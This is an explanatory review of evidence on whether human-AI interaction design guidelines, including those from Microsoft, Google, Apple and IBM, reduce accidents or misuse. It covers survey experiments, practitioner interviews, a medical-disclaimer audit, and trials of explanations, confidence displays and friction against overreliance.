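# Do human-AI interaction design guidelines reduce accidents or misuse?

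## What do the guidelines ask for, and what would count as working?

Human-AI interaction guidelines are recommendations on how an AI system should present itself to users, warn them, and let them correct or supervise it. Their main readers are the designers and product managers who build AI features. A typical guideline is one line, such as "make clear what the system can do", followed by a sentence of explanation and examples from real products. Microsoft, Google, Apple and IBM have each issued a set, and so have regulators and safety bodies.

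Long before AI products were common, usability researchers had rules that interfaces should behave consistently and prevent errors. AI products have trouble with both. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a search engine may return different results to different people, that an autocomplete tool may change its suggestions after an update, and that mistakes are common in any system that works by inference. The team, mostly at Microsoft, gathered 168 candidate recommendations from industry, public articles and academic papers and reduced them to 18. The failures they mention range from embarrassing autocomplete errors to the harm that can follow when people cannot understand or control a semi-autonomous car. But a product can become clearer and more pleasant to use without injuring fewer people, so the claim that guidelines prevent harm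 needs separate evidence.

### Five of Microsoft's guidelines in products

To check the wording, the Microsoft team asked 49 design practitioners to look for applications and violations of each guideline in 20 popular products. Their examples help show what the short guidelines mean in practice.

Guideline 1 is "make clear what the system can do". A fitness tracker met it by listing everything it measures and explaining how. A voice assistant violated it by waking up without indicating which commands it would accept. Meeting the guideline can take very little. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel*, an entry in the company's online library of examples, presents the loading message "Analyzing the data" as an example of applying it.

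Guideline 2, "make clear how well the system can do what it can do", means that designers should help users understand how often the system may make mistakes. One practitioner praised a music service for hedging with the phrase "we think you'll like". Another criticized a navigation app for showing arrival times without indicating how accurate they were.

Under Guideline 9, "support efficient correction", users should be able to edit or recover easily when the system is wrong. If a map app saves the wrong parking spot, the driver can drag the marker to the right place. In Microsoft's *Copilot in Word*, the user can keep, adjust, regenerate or delete a draft. One step counter did not meet the guideline because its owner could delete a wrong reading but not change it.

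Guideline 10, "scope services when in doubt", means that a system should ask, or do less, when it is unsure what the user wants. For example, a phone keyboard might offer three or four words instead of inserting one. The team's first list also had two separate items that matter for safety, one on telling users when to take control and one on falling back to a human. The researchers found few examples of either, judged both to be instances of Guideline 10, and merged them into it, but neither appears in the final wording.

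Guideline 11 is "make clear why the system did what it did". A shopping site applied it with a "Why recommended" link, while a navigation app violated it by calling its route the best without giving the criteria.

Guidelines 1, 2 and 11 call for transparency, which means telling users that they are dealing with AI, what it can do, how sure it is, or why it gave an answer. Guidelines 9 and 10 are about control, which makes human oversight easier. Human oversight here means that someone is assigned to watch a system's outputs and step in when they are wrong or dangerous, and these two guidelines don't assign anyone to do that.

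Most of these examples come from products whose mistakes do little harm, such as music recommenders. Amershi and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that semi-autonomous vehicles, robot-assisted surgery and financial systems might need specialised guidelines.

### How the other sets compare

Google and Apple published their guidelines within about a month of Microsoft's, in May and June 2019. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the three. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) presents IBM's later principles for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code).

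| Company | Size of the set | Where the emphasis lies |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2019) | 18 guidelines | Users' understanding of the system, nearly 40% of the set |
| Google (2019) | 113 guidelines | Training data and model design, as well as the interface |
| Apple (2019) | 59 guidelines | Smooth use: preventing errors, offering several options, showing confidence |
| IBM (2024) | 6 principles, 24 strategies | Outputs that vary and may be flawed; when to rely on them |

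The companies also based their guidelines on different sources. The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), from Google's PAIR research team, draws on academic research, outside experts and the experience of over a hundred employees. Apple gave no references or data and seems to have relied on its own design tradition.

Wright and colleagues sorted 194 statements from the three 2019 sets into twelve categories by topic, including errors (26 statements), explainability, confidence, privacy and fairness. No category is about physical injury or people who use a system to hurt others. The later documents come closer to covering these harms. IBM says designers should test and monitor for harms to users, make uncertainty visible, and use "friction", meaning features that slow people down at important decisions so they think before accepting an output. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by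 PAIR* (2025) lists five newer Google principles, one of which is to treat safety as a task that changes as the product and its users change.

Regulators and safety bodies begin with the harm they want to prevent. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and in the United States the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rates how well partly automated cars keep their drivers attentive. These efforts cover some of the same subjects as the companies' guidelines, but a legal duty gives developers a much stronger reason to act than a design handbook does.

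### From a published line to a prevented injury

A guideline could count as working if it reduces accidents or misuse. An accident is unintended harm that occurs while an AI system is in use, as when a patient receives a drug she is allergic to because an AI summary left the allergy out. Misuse is use of a system outside the conditions it was made for. Inattentive misuse is careless, as when a driver reads a phone in a car that steers itself but needs supervision. Deliberate misuse is intended to do harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write emails that trick people out of their savings.

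Many accidents with AI happen through overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Another is lack of time. A tired doctor with no special faith in computers may accept a wrong suggestion because she does not have ten minutes to check it, and a design that corrects her beliefs about the machine will not give her more time.

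Guidelines on transparency and correction can do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because they are meant for users who want the right answer. Telling a fraudster that a chatbot sometimes makes mistakes doesn't hinder him, and making its drafts easy to edit helps him. IBM's strategy of restricting capabilities beyond the intended use is more relevant to misuse, but it limits what the system will do rather than informing the user.

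For accidents and inattentive misuse there is a plausible route from guideline to prevention. It has six links:

1. Someone publishes the guideline.
2. A developer adopts it.
3. The interface changes.
4. Users behave differently.
5. Fewer errors follow.
6. Fewer people come to harm.

Guideline 2 can serve as a test case because Google's chatbot Gemini contains a clear example of it. In January 2025, Gemini's welcome screen included the line "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it". Microsoft's *Google Gemini* (2025), another entry in the example library, presents that line as an application of the guideline.

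Guidelines can fail at the publication stage if their wording is too vague to act on. An early version of Guideline 2 was "set appropriate expectations", which a designer could satisfy with almost anything. The final version is better because it refers to how often the system makes mistakes. The advice could also be wrong. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, the company's web page for designers, describes the set as "evidence-based best practices", and a product team may take that to mean that the practices have been shown to reduce harm.

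Adoption is voluntary and patchy. In the 20 products of 2019, practitioners reported more violations than applications for each of Guidelines 2 and 11. Ordinary web design has a similar record. Weisz and colleagues cite a survey of 500 companies' websites in which the average site followed 5.5 of 11 common guidelines. They also cite critics who object that companies face no consequences for ignoring AI guidelines. When a product does have a recommended feature, the guideline may not be the reason. Google has its own guidebook and may have had legal reasons for the Gemini notice, so Microsoft's listing of that notice as an example is not evidence that anyone at Google was following Microsoft.

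Developers can implement the same guideline minimally or more fully. Guideline 2 is meant to help users understand how often the system errs. Users learn from the Gemini notice only that it errs, not how often or on which questions, and the notice shares a screen with text about terms, privacy and location data. A second entry under the same title, Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, describes a fuller implementation, a "Double-check response" button that compares the answer with Google search results and highlights statements in green or orange by how similar they are to those results. Users can act on this, but false statements can also match web pages, so a widespread misconception could well be highlighted in green.

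Even if the notice is present and accurate, a user still has to read it, believe it, remember it when a wrong answer would matter, and then check the answer. People may stop noticing a line that never changes. The notice might also lead them to rely on the system more. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance "can backfire" and advises teams to test them with their actual users. For example, people could assume that a checking feature means the answer has already been checked.

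More checking does not guarantee fewer errors, either. Someone may verify nine correct answers and accept a tenth, wrong one without checking it, or check a false claim against a website that repeats it. A general warning can also make people suspicious of every answer, so that they reject good ones along with bad. In medicine, rejecting a correct suggestion can do as much harm as accepting a wrong one.

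Even a real fall in errors may not reduce injuries. A wrong release date for a film hurts nobody, and a pharmacist may catch a wrong dose before the patient takes it. A notice that removes a thousand trivial mistakes but none of the dangerous ones lowers the error count without improving safety. A small drop in errors might improve safety a great deal, however, if it is concentrated in questions about medicines.

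An effect can shrink quickly over several steps, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose half of all products carry the notice, one user in five takes it in, a quarter of those users check a given answer, and a check exposes half of the mistakes. The notice then leads users to catch 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 of all mistakes, or a little over 1%. The real steps are not independent in this way, since people with more at stake probably check more, and the true figure could be several times higher. But even with strong evidence for one step, we would still know little about the overall effect.

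### How to measure an effect

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether a design changes an outcome. Researchers assign participants to conditions by chance, so that the groups should differ, apart from luck, only in the thing being tested. Sometimes it is impractical to assign individuals separately, for instance when one clinician would have to use two versions of a program in the same morning. A cluster-randomised trial instead assigns whole groups, such as all patients of one clinician, to a condition.

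Many trials report their result as an odds ratio. In a hypothetical trial, 2,000 people each receive a chatbot answer containing a planted mistake, and half of them also see a warning notice. Without the notice, 200 of 1,000 accept the mistake, so the odds of accepting it are 200 to 800, or 0.25. With the notice, 150 of 1,000 accept it, so the odds are 150 to 850, or about 0.18. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.71. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and a value below 1 means that acceptance was less common with the notice. The share of people who accepted the mistake fell from 20% to 15%, a drop of 25%, not the 29% that an odds ratio of 0.71 might suggest.

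Chance alone will make two groups differ somewhat, so researchers also give a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. In the imaginary trial, the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.89, entirely below 1. With the same percentages but only 100 people in each group, it would run from 0.34 to 1.47, so the notice could help a lot, do nothing, or make matters worse. Readers often take such a result as proof that a measure has no effect, when the trial was too small to tell.

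Trials need to be very large when the outcome is injury. If a system seriously harmed one user in 10,000 and a better design halved that rate, a trial would need roughly 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few researchers can run a trial that large, so they usually measure a surrogate outcome, which is something easier to measure than harm, such as how much users trust the system, how long drivers glance away from the road, or how many errors expert reviewers find. A surrogate is useful only if it is closely connected to harm. Error counts are more closely connected to injuries than trust ratings are, because a change in trust has to affect behaviour, and then errors, before it affects injuries.

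Records of real accidents avoid the surrogate problem, but the number of incidents must be divided by exposure to give a rate. Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles, consultations or queries. A product with twice as many incidents as its rival but four times the use has half the incident rate.

### Two comparisons that look alike

To test a guideline, a trial has to compare different designs of the same AI tool. Even a large and careful trial leaves the guideline untested if it only compares people who have the tool with people who don't.

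In a hypothetical clinic, doctors make errors in 100 of every 1,000 consultations. One group of doctors gets an AI assistant with a bare interface, and their errors fall to 70 per 1,000. A second group gets the same assistant with a display of how confident it is, in line with Guideline 2, and their errors also fall to 70. A trial comparing the second version with no assistant would show 30 fewer errors per 1,000 consultations, and the researchers might credit the design, even though the confidence display contributed nothing to the reduction.

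A guideline can also reduce errors in a tool that still does harm overall. Suppose errors per 1,000 consultations rose from 100 without the assistant to 130 with the bare assistant, but only to 115 with the confidence display. Following the guideline would have prevented 15 errors, but the clinic would still be better off without the assistant. A regulator deciding whether to allow the tool needs to know about the rise from 100 to 115, while a designer deciding whether to follow the guideline needs to know about the fall from 130 to 115.

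A fair comparison of designs also requires keeping the underlying AI model the same. Companies often change several things in one release, and if they introduce a more accurate model and a new warning in the same week, either could have caused a later drop in errors. Similarly, if a redesign applies six guidelines together, a trial can show that the redesign helped but not which guidelines were responsible.

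## Has anyone tested the guidelines themselves?

Microsoft's guidelines have had the most direct testing. Wright and colleagues noted that, of the three sets from 2019, only Microsoft's came with an explicit account of how it was developed and evaluated. Design practitioners checked the guidelines against real products before publication, and in a later study, software users compared products that followed them with products that did not. Neither study measured errors or injuries.

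### Practitioners check the wording

Amershi and colleagues had 49 practitioners check 20 products against the guidelines. All of them had worked in or studied human-computer interaction for at least a year. Each looked for examples of every guideline in one AI feature of a product they knew, such as route planning in a navigation app. They rated the examples on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied", or marked the guideline as irrelevant. They also rated how clearly each guideline was worded.

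After cleaning the data, the team had 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral examples and 106 "does not apply" responses. Every guideline appeared in every product category except Guideline 10 in social networks and Guideline 14, "update and adapt cautiously", in activity trackers. Some participants said these two were hard to observe in a single session.

Participants in the exercise also confused Guideline 1 with Guideline 2 or 11 in 13 instances, so the team reworded all three to make the differences clearer. Eleven experts then compared the old and new wording of nine guidelines and preferred the new wording for eight. Five of the experts still found Guidelines 1 and 2 somewhat hard to tell apart. That could matter for safety, because a designer who confuses them may list what a system can do and believe she has also told users how often it fails.

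The study is good evidence that designers can understand the guidelines and recognise them in products. It could not show that following them helps anyone, because the team counted both applications and violations as evidence that a guideline was relevant. For example, a navigation app that did not explain its choice of route supported the relevance of Guideline 11 whether or not any driver was worse off. Practitioners also judged similar products differently. One thought that social bias could not affect a navigation app, while another noticed that the lack of a walking speed setting in such an app reflected an assumption that every user was healthy.

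### An experiment for each guideline

*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) reports 18 experiments, one per guideline. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft, and two of them had helped write the guidelines. In a factorial survey, participants answer questions about short descriptions in which the researchers vary chosen details, so nobody in these experiments used a product.

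Each participant read about two fictional products, Kelso and Ione, one that applied the guideline and one that violated it. The researchers randomised the order and the names. For Guideline 1, both products had a coach that comments on a practice talk. One coach listed what it would give feedback on (speaking speed, filler words and inappropriate words), while the other offered only to "help you improve your presentation style".

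The researchers also varied the description of the AI's performance. Some participants read that both products made occasional mistakes but worked well "most of the time", while others read that the products worked well only "sometimes".

The team recruited 1,300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. After setting aside two experiments and excluding people who failed an attention check, it analysed answers from 1,043 participants, between 60 and 69 per guideline. They rated each product on 13 seven-point scales:

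- Five scales covered feelings: in control, productive, secure, inadequate and uncertain.
- Four covered trust, reliability, suspicion and the expectation of harm.
- Four covered usefulness, performance, the intention to use the product and the likelihood of recommending it.

Participants then saw the two descriptions side by side, chose the product they would rather use and explained why. Overall, 904 of the 1,043 (87%) chose the product that applied the guideline.

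Li and colleagues calculated an effect size for the ratings, generalized eta-squared, which estimates the share of the variation in a rating associated with following or violating the guideline, so a value of 0.20 means about a fifth. They treated values below 0.02 as negligible, 0.02 to 0.13 as small, 0.13 to 0.26 as medium, and 0.26 or more as large.

| Guideline | What the product that applied it did | Share preferring it | Examples of effects on ratings |
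|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make clear what the system can do | Listed what the speaking coach checks | 86% | Small on three ratings, none statistically significant |
| 3. Time services based on context | Held back email alerts when the user was busy | 81% | Medium on control (0.16) |
| 4. Show contextually relevant information | Gave the workplace's own meanings of acronyms | 61% | Negligible on all |
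| 5. Match relevant social norms | Wrote "Consider using", not "You made a mistake" | 74% | Small on feeling secure (0.02) |
| 6. Mitigate social biases | Showed varied people in image searches for doctors | 94% | Large on trust (0.30) |
| 7. Support efficient invocation | Had a button to request slide layouts | 97% | Medium on control (0.21) |
| 8. Support efficient dismissal | Had a button to dismiss layout suggestions | 92% | Medium on control (0.23) |
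| 9. Support efficient correction | Let users change a suggested layout | 93% | Large on control (0.32), medium on trust (0.20) |
| 10. Scope services when in doubt | Offered several words instead of inserting one | 94% | Medium on control (0.20), small on trust (0.09) |
| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Offered an explanation of suggested charts | 98% | Medium on trust (0.14) |
| 12. Remember recent interactions | Listed recent files to attach | 87% | Small on usefulness (0.02), negligible on the rest |
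| 13. Learn from user behavior | Adapted layouts to past choices | 82% | Medium on usefulness (0.17) |
| 14. Update and adapt cautiously | Changed only part of its menu | 81% | Small on control (0.09) |
| 15. Encourage granular feedback | Let users comment on suggested charts | 91% | Small on most ratings |
| 17. Provide global controls | Let users mark contacts as important | 89% | Small on control (0.10) |
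| 18. Notify users about changes | Announced changes to email sorting | 90% | Small on feeling secure (0.04) |

These figures are not a ranking of the guidelines, because each experiment described a different feature. Guideline 4 might have done better if its experiment had described something other than acronyms. Eleven of the 26 people who rejected the workplace definitions found them too limiting, and others worried about mistakes or privacy. A minority liked the blunt writing assistant in the Guideline 5 experiment, including one participant who wrote that its confident tone "makes me trust it more than I trust myself".

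In 13 of the 16 experiments, the researchers found no significant evidence that a guideline mattered more or less when the AI product performed poorly. They suspect that a single sentence about mistakes could not reproduce the frustration of using an unreliable product. The survey's evidence is therefore weakest on how people respond when the AI is often wrong, which is when a guideline would have to prevent accidents.

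### The two experiments that failed

Li and colleagues discarded the results for Guidelines 2 and 16 because the paired descriptions did not differ as intended. For Guideline 16, "convey the consequences of user actions", one product showed a message when the user clicked "like" or "dislike", and the other briefly changed the button's colour. Most participants took the colour change as feedback too, so both products had applied the guideline to some extent.

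In the failed test of Guideline 2, a slide-design tool that applied the guideline offered "designs you might like", and one that violated it offered "designs you will like". Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 could not tell the descriptions apart. Another 20 noticed the different word but did not take it as a sign of how well the product might work. Together they make up 70% of the group.

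In the 2019 study, a practitioner rated a very similar phrase, "we think you'll like", as a clear application of Guideline 2. Designers who know the guideline can apparently see a warning in wording from which most users learn nothing about errors. The participants in this experiment saw the two versions side by side and were paid to look for differences, but someone hurrying through a real task would have neither advantage. The experiment doesn't show whether a plainer statement, such as an error rate, would have worked.

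### Why preferences are surrogate outcomes

Even in the 16 successful experiments, the ratings are very indirect evidence about harm. The researchers described office software, whose mistakes participants judged to be of medium importance. They left out self-driving cars and healthcare because errors there can cause extreme harm and because they thought experts should evaluate such products. This was sensible for a consumer survey, but it excluded the settings where a guideline could prevent the most injuries.

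Trust is a particularly poor proxy for safety. Li and colleagues counted higher trust as a benefit, but more trust prevents accidents only if the product is trustworthy. In the Guideline 11 experiment, participants learned that an explanation was available but never saw it. They trusted the product more anyway, and the increase was slightly larger when the AI performed poorly. Li and colleagues call this concerning and warn that it could lead people to trust a system too much. If a spreadsheet suggested a misleading chart, a user reassured by the presence of a "why" button might be less likely to check the numbers, and the survey would still record the user's higher trust as an improvement.

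The rating closest to safety was how strongly participants agreed that the product would have a "harmful or injurious outcome". Applying the guideline had a negligible effect on this rating in at least half of the 16 experiments. The ratings recorded what participants expected from a description, so even a large effect would not have shown that fewer people were hurt.

The results on control are somewhat more encouraging. The preference for Guideline 9 reflects more than a feeling of control, because users need to be able to edit a wrong slide layout to fix it. But the survey could not show whether they would notice that a layout was wrong. To find that out, researchers have to give people tasks and count the mistakes they miss.

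Li and colleagues present their method as a cheap first step, not as a replacement for such tests. Building two working versions of an AI product is expensive, and mock-ups reproduce its unpredictable errors badly. With written descriptions, a team can test one guideline at a time and compare several designs before building any of them. Participants who completed the survey received about $5 each, or a few hundred dollars in total per guideline.

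The failed Guideline 2 experiment is a good argument for surveying users early. A pilot with five people per condition missed the problem, but the full survey revealed it before anyone had built a product that relied on the word "might" to warn users. A survey like this can rule out a warning that users don't notice, but it can't establish that users will act differently when they do notice one.

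### Different users, different ratings

Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, reanalysed the same data to look for differences between users, which an average can also hide. Of the original participants, 1,016 had properly completed a 36-question survey about how they approach technology. It covered their attitude to risk, confidence with computers, motives for using technology, and ways of gathering information and learning new software. The researchers split people at the median on each trait and compared the two halves' ratings.

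In a February 2023 version of the paper, they reported 112 disparities across 15 of the 16 experiments. Attitude to risk accounted for 33, and in 30 of those the risk-averse participants gave the lower ratings. The most common pattern for risk was that applying a guideline raised both groups' ratings, but the risk-averse group's ratings remained lower. But in four experiments, applying the guideline closed a gap on at least one rating.

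The total is probably too high, because it includes differences that are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the Guideline 4 experiment, 16 of the 20 comparisons by attitude to risk were significant before the correction and 10 were after it. The overall tendency is still hard to dismiss, because so many of the differences are in the same direction.

Anderson and colleagues treat these gaps as a fairness problem, since cautious users get less out of the product. For Guideline 11, they suggest that risk-tolerant people felt in control just from knowing an explanation existed, while risk-averse people may have needed to read it. If so, the cautious group's lower ratings were reasonable, and the satisfied users could be more prone to overreliance. But then redesigning the feature until everyone felt equally in control might make it more pleasant and less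 safe.

### Do product teams use the guidelines?

Interviews with product teams give some idea of how developers use guidelines. For *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. They found that AI projects rarely begin with users' needs, and that designers more often have to design the user experience around what the AI can already do.

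This makes some guidelines hard to follow late in a project. A designer can add an undo button near the end, but she can't tell users how often a system fails without error rates from the engineers, measured on cases like the ones users will bring. The more successful teams in the interviews shared such technical details early and put off committing to a design.

For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 designers, researchers and product managers about Google's People + AI Guidebook. The interviewees came from 23 teams, two of which worked on medical diagnosis. Sixteen of the 31 worked at Google, and the study recruited only people who had already used the guidebook. The interviews can therefore show how willing users apply it, but not how many teams ignore it.

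Much of that use had little to do with any particular product. People gave talks based on the guidebook and built courses around it, and 11 of the 23 teams used it as a benchmark for guidelines they had written themselves. Several participants used it to win arguments. A product manager said a recommendation is a "stronger pitch" when it is tied to a published principle instead of someone's personal taste.

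Most participants also recalled cases in which the guidebook influenced a product decision. One design manager's team added explanations and user controls because of it. But most teams discovered serious problems only during testing or after launch, when changes are expensive. A designer who worked on image classification said early features had launched without good ways for users to give feedback, and that the team still needed better controls to help people "avoid harmful experiences". Other participants had little say over the basic design, because the decision to use machine learning came before they joined.

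Participants often believed that the guidebook had improved their products, though several found the improvement hard to measure. When they did measure it, they mostly looked at adoption, satisfaction, engagement, completed tasks and the time needed to resolve a problem. A team that judges designs by speed or engagement may remove a safety feature such as a confirmation step, because it slows people down by making them stop and check an answer. One researcher's colleagues had asked how to prioritize explanations and whether to include them in the first release.

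Guidelines may lead to more changes when they come with a procedure for applying them. Microsoft offers a workbook that helps teams decide which of its guidelines to apply and how. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) describes an interactive tool built around 22 guidelines for responsible AI. Fourteen employees of one technology company tried the tool. In earlier interviews at the same company, practitioners had trouble picturing how well their own systems complied.

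In a field study by Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), three AI product teams used GenderMag, an established method for finding features that serve some kinds of users badly. The teams found 83 such faults of types specific to AI products, and their fixes covered 47 of them. The study shows that product teams can turn design advice into changes, at least when researchers are observing them. But the faults were barriers to use, and fixing one does not necessarily prevent an injury.

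None of these studies links a team's adoption of guidelines to the number of errors or injuries among its users. They provide some evidence that published guidelines can lead to changes in an interface, but that evidence comes mainly from people who were already interested in the guidelines.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Audits of finished products don't rely on what teams report about themselves. A medical disclaimer, which tells the user that a chatbot is not a doctor, is among the simplest forms of transparency and takes almost no effort to add. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma et al., 2025) measured how often AI models included one. The share of answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. When models interpreted medical images, including mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs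 of skin, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The major companies' guidelines were available throughout this period, so publishing advice on transparency did not prevent the decline in warnings. Developers may still have been transparent in other ways, since these percentages cover only the models' answers and a company can put a permanent notice elsewhere on the screen. They may also have judged that more accurate models needed fewer warnings, although users then have less reason to doubt a rare wrong answer.

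Sharma and colleagues recommend that developers include a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to the severity of the case. Their counts show how rare disclaimers have become, but not whether patients made safer decisions when disclaimers were common.

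## Do the recommended features reduce errors in experiments?

Researchers have run many experiments on three features that guidelines often recommend: explanations, displays of confidence, and friction. In most of them, participants answer questions with advice from an AI system, and the researchers make sure that some of the advice is wrong. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can count mistakes, which are a closer measure of harm than the preferences in Microsoft's survey.

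Participants can err by accepting wrong advice (overreliance) or rejecting right advice (underreliance). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that appropriate reliance means avoiding both. A fall in overreliance alone is weak evidence that a feature works, because almost anything that makes people suspicious of an AI will reduce overreliance, including a message telling them to ignore it.

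### Explanations

An explanation could help a user spot a mistake. If an AI's explanation for recommending penicillin is that the patient has no allergies, a nurse who knows the patient is allergic to it can see the error. But people may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and never examine it, since finding a flaw takes effort and knowledge.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether explanations improve decisions. It used three tasks, with about 100 online workers for each version of each task. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on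 the words that most influenced the AI's judgement of a review.

The explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the recommendation and the confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the AI's choice reached 88%. Explanations written by a human did no better than the automatic ones. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped slightly even when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were obvious enough to make people wary.

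Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually explain their answers without being asked, though the explanations may not describe how the model produced the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations in an experiment whose analysis plan they had published in advance. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

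| What came with the answer | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, more confident, and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

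Links did better, because people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When a wrong answer came with links alone, people clicked about 28% of the time. This could account for the ten-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers if a little over a third of those who clicked changed their minds. Even with links, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. The links led to real and relevant pages, so these results may not apply to a chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented sources.

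People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. For example, one wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so those questions may have differed in other ways. But the result fits an earlier finding, cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer to a problem is easier than solving it. A completed crossword is easier to check than to fill in, for example, but a medical opinion may take as much expertise to check as to write.

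### Displayed confidence

A confidence score applies Guideline 2, "make clear how well the system can do what it can do", to each answer. If the scores are reliable, a user with time to check only ten of a hundred answers can choose the ten most likely to be wrong.

Showing people an AI's confidence helps them catch errors only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected confidence scores from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about science, long texts, factual knowledge and deception. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, its scores were no better than chance at separating the two. People who used those scores to decide which answers to check would have been choosing almost at random.

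More accurate confidence scores don't prevent every error. Bansal and colleagues adjusted their AI's scores on the reviews to match its accuracy more closely, and they tested a design that gave arguments for two answers when confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in the uncertain cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve. They still had to solve the hard cases themselves, and some of the AI's mistakes had high confidence scores. Of the 90 people who mentioned using the scores, about a quarter described a fixed cut-off, such as accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%, which means also accepting every mistake above the cut-off.

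Every group that received recommendations on the beer reviews also saw the confidence scores, so the rise from 82% to 89% measures the effect of the whole tool and is not evidence for confidence displays either.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, did compare answers with and without a display. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, along with answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four answers were right and four were wrong. The researchers assigned participants by chance to one of four versions:

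- The first showed the answer with no sign of uncertainty.
- The second added a bar with one percentage for the whole answer.
- The third added a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning.
- The fourth shaded individual words, in darker red where the model had been less sure of the word.

Participants could also follow links and search the web. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no display of uncertainty. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less outside the chatbot. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, but with about 48 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

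One plausible explanation is that users treated the displays as a substitute for checking. A paragraph with only a few red words can look as though someone has already checked it and marked the problems. But the shading reflects how likely the model was to choose each word, which depends on phrasing as well as facts, so a false statement in a standard phrase could appear with no shading.

Expressing uncertainty in words may work better, but the effect depends on the phrasing. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect. Microsoft's failed test of Guideline 2 also depended on a small difference in wording, between "might like" and "will like".

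### Friction before accepting an answer

IBM's principles recommend friction at important decisions. Researchers have mostly studied one kind, the cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think about a problem before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation use checklists and planned pauses for the same purpose. People who have to answer before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look more closely.

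In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions. They analysed results from 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave suggestions, but in a quarter of cases it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

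When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they faced friction. Friction also raised the rate at which they found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people who had no AI found it in 49% of the same cases. Friction therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

Across all the questions, friction made no significant difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with friction and 56% without it. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these figures imply that people with friction did slightly worse when the advice was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. None of the three forms of friction was significantly better than the others, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than the other two. Among people who saw the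 advice immediately, a message about the AI's confidence also made no significant difference.

Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. This is another reason not to use preference ratings, such as those in Microsoft's survey, to measure safety.

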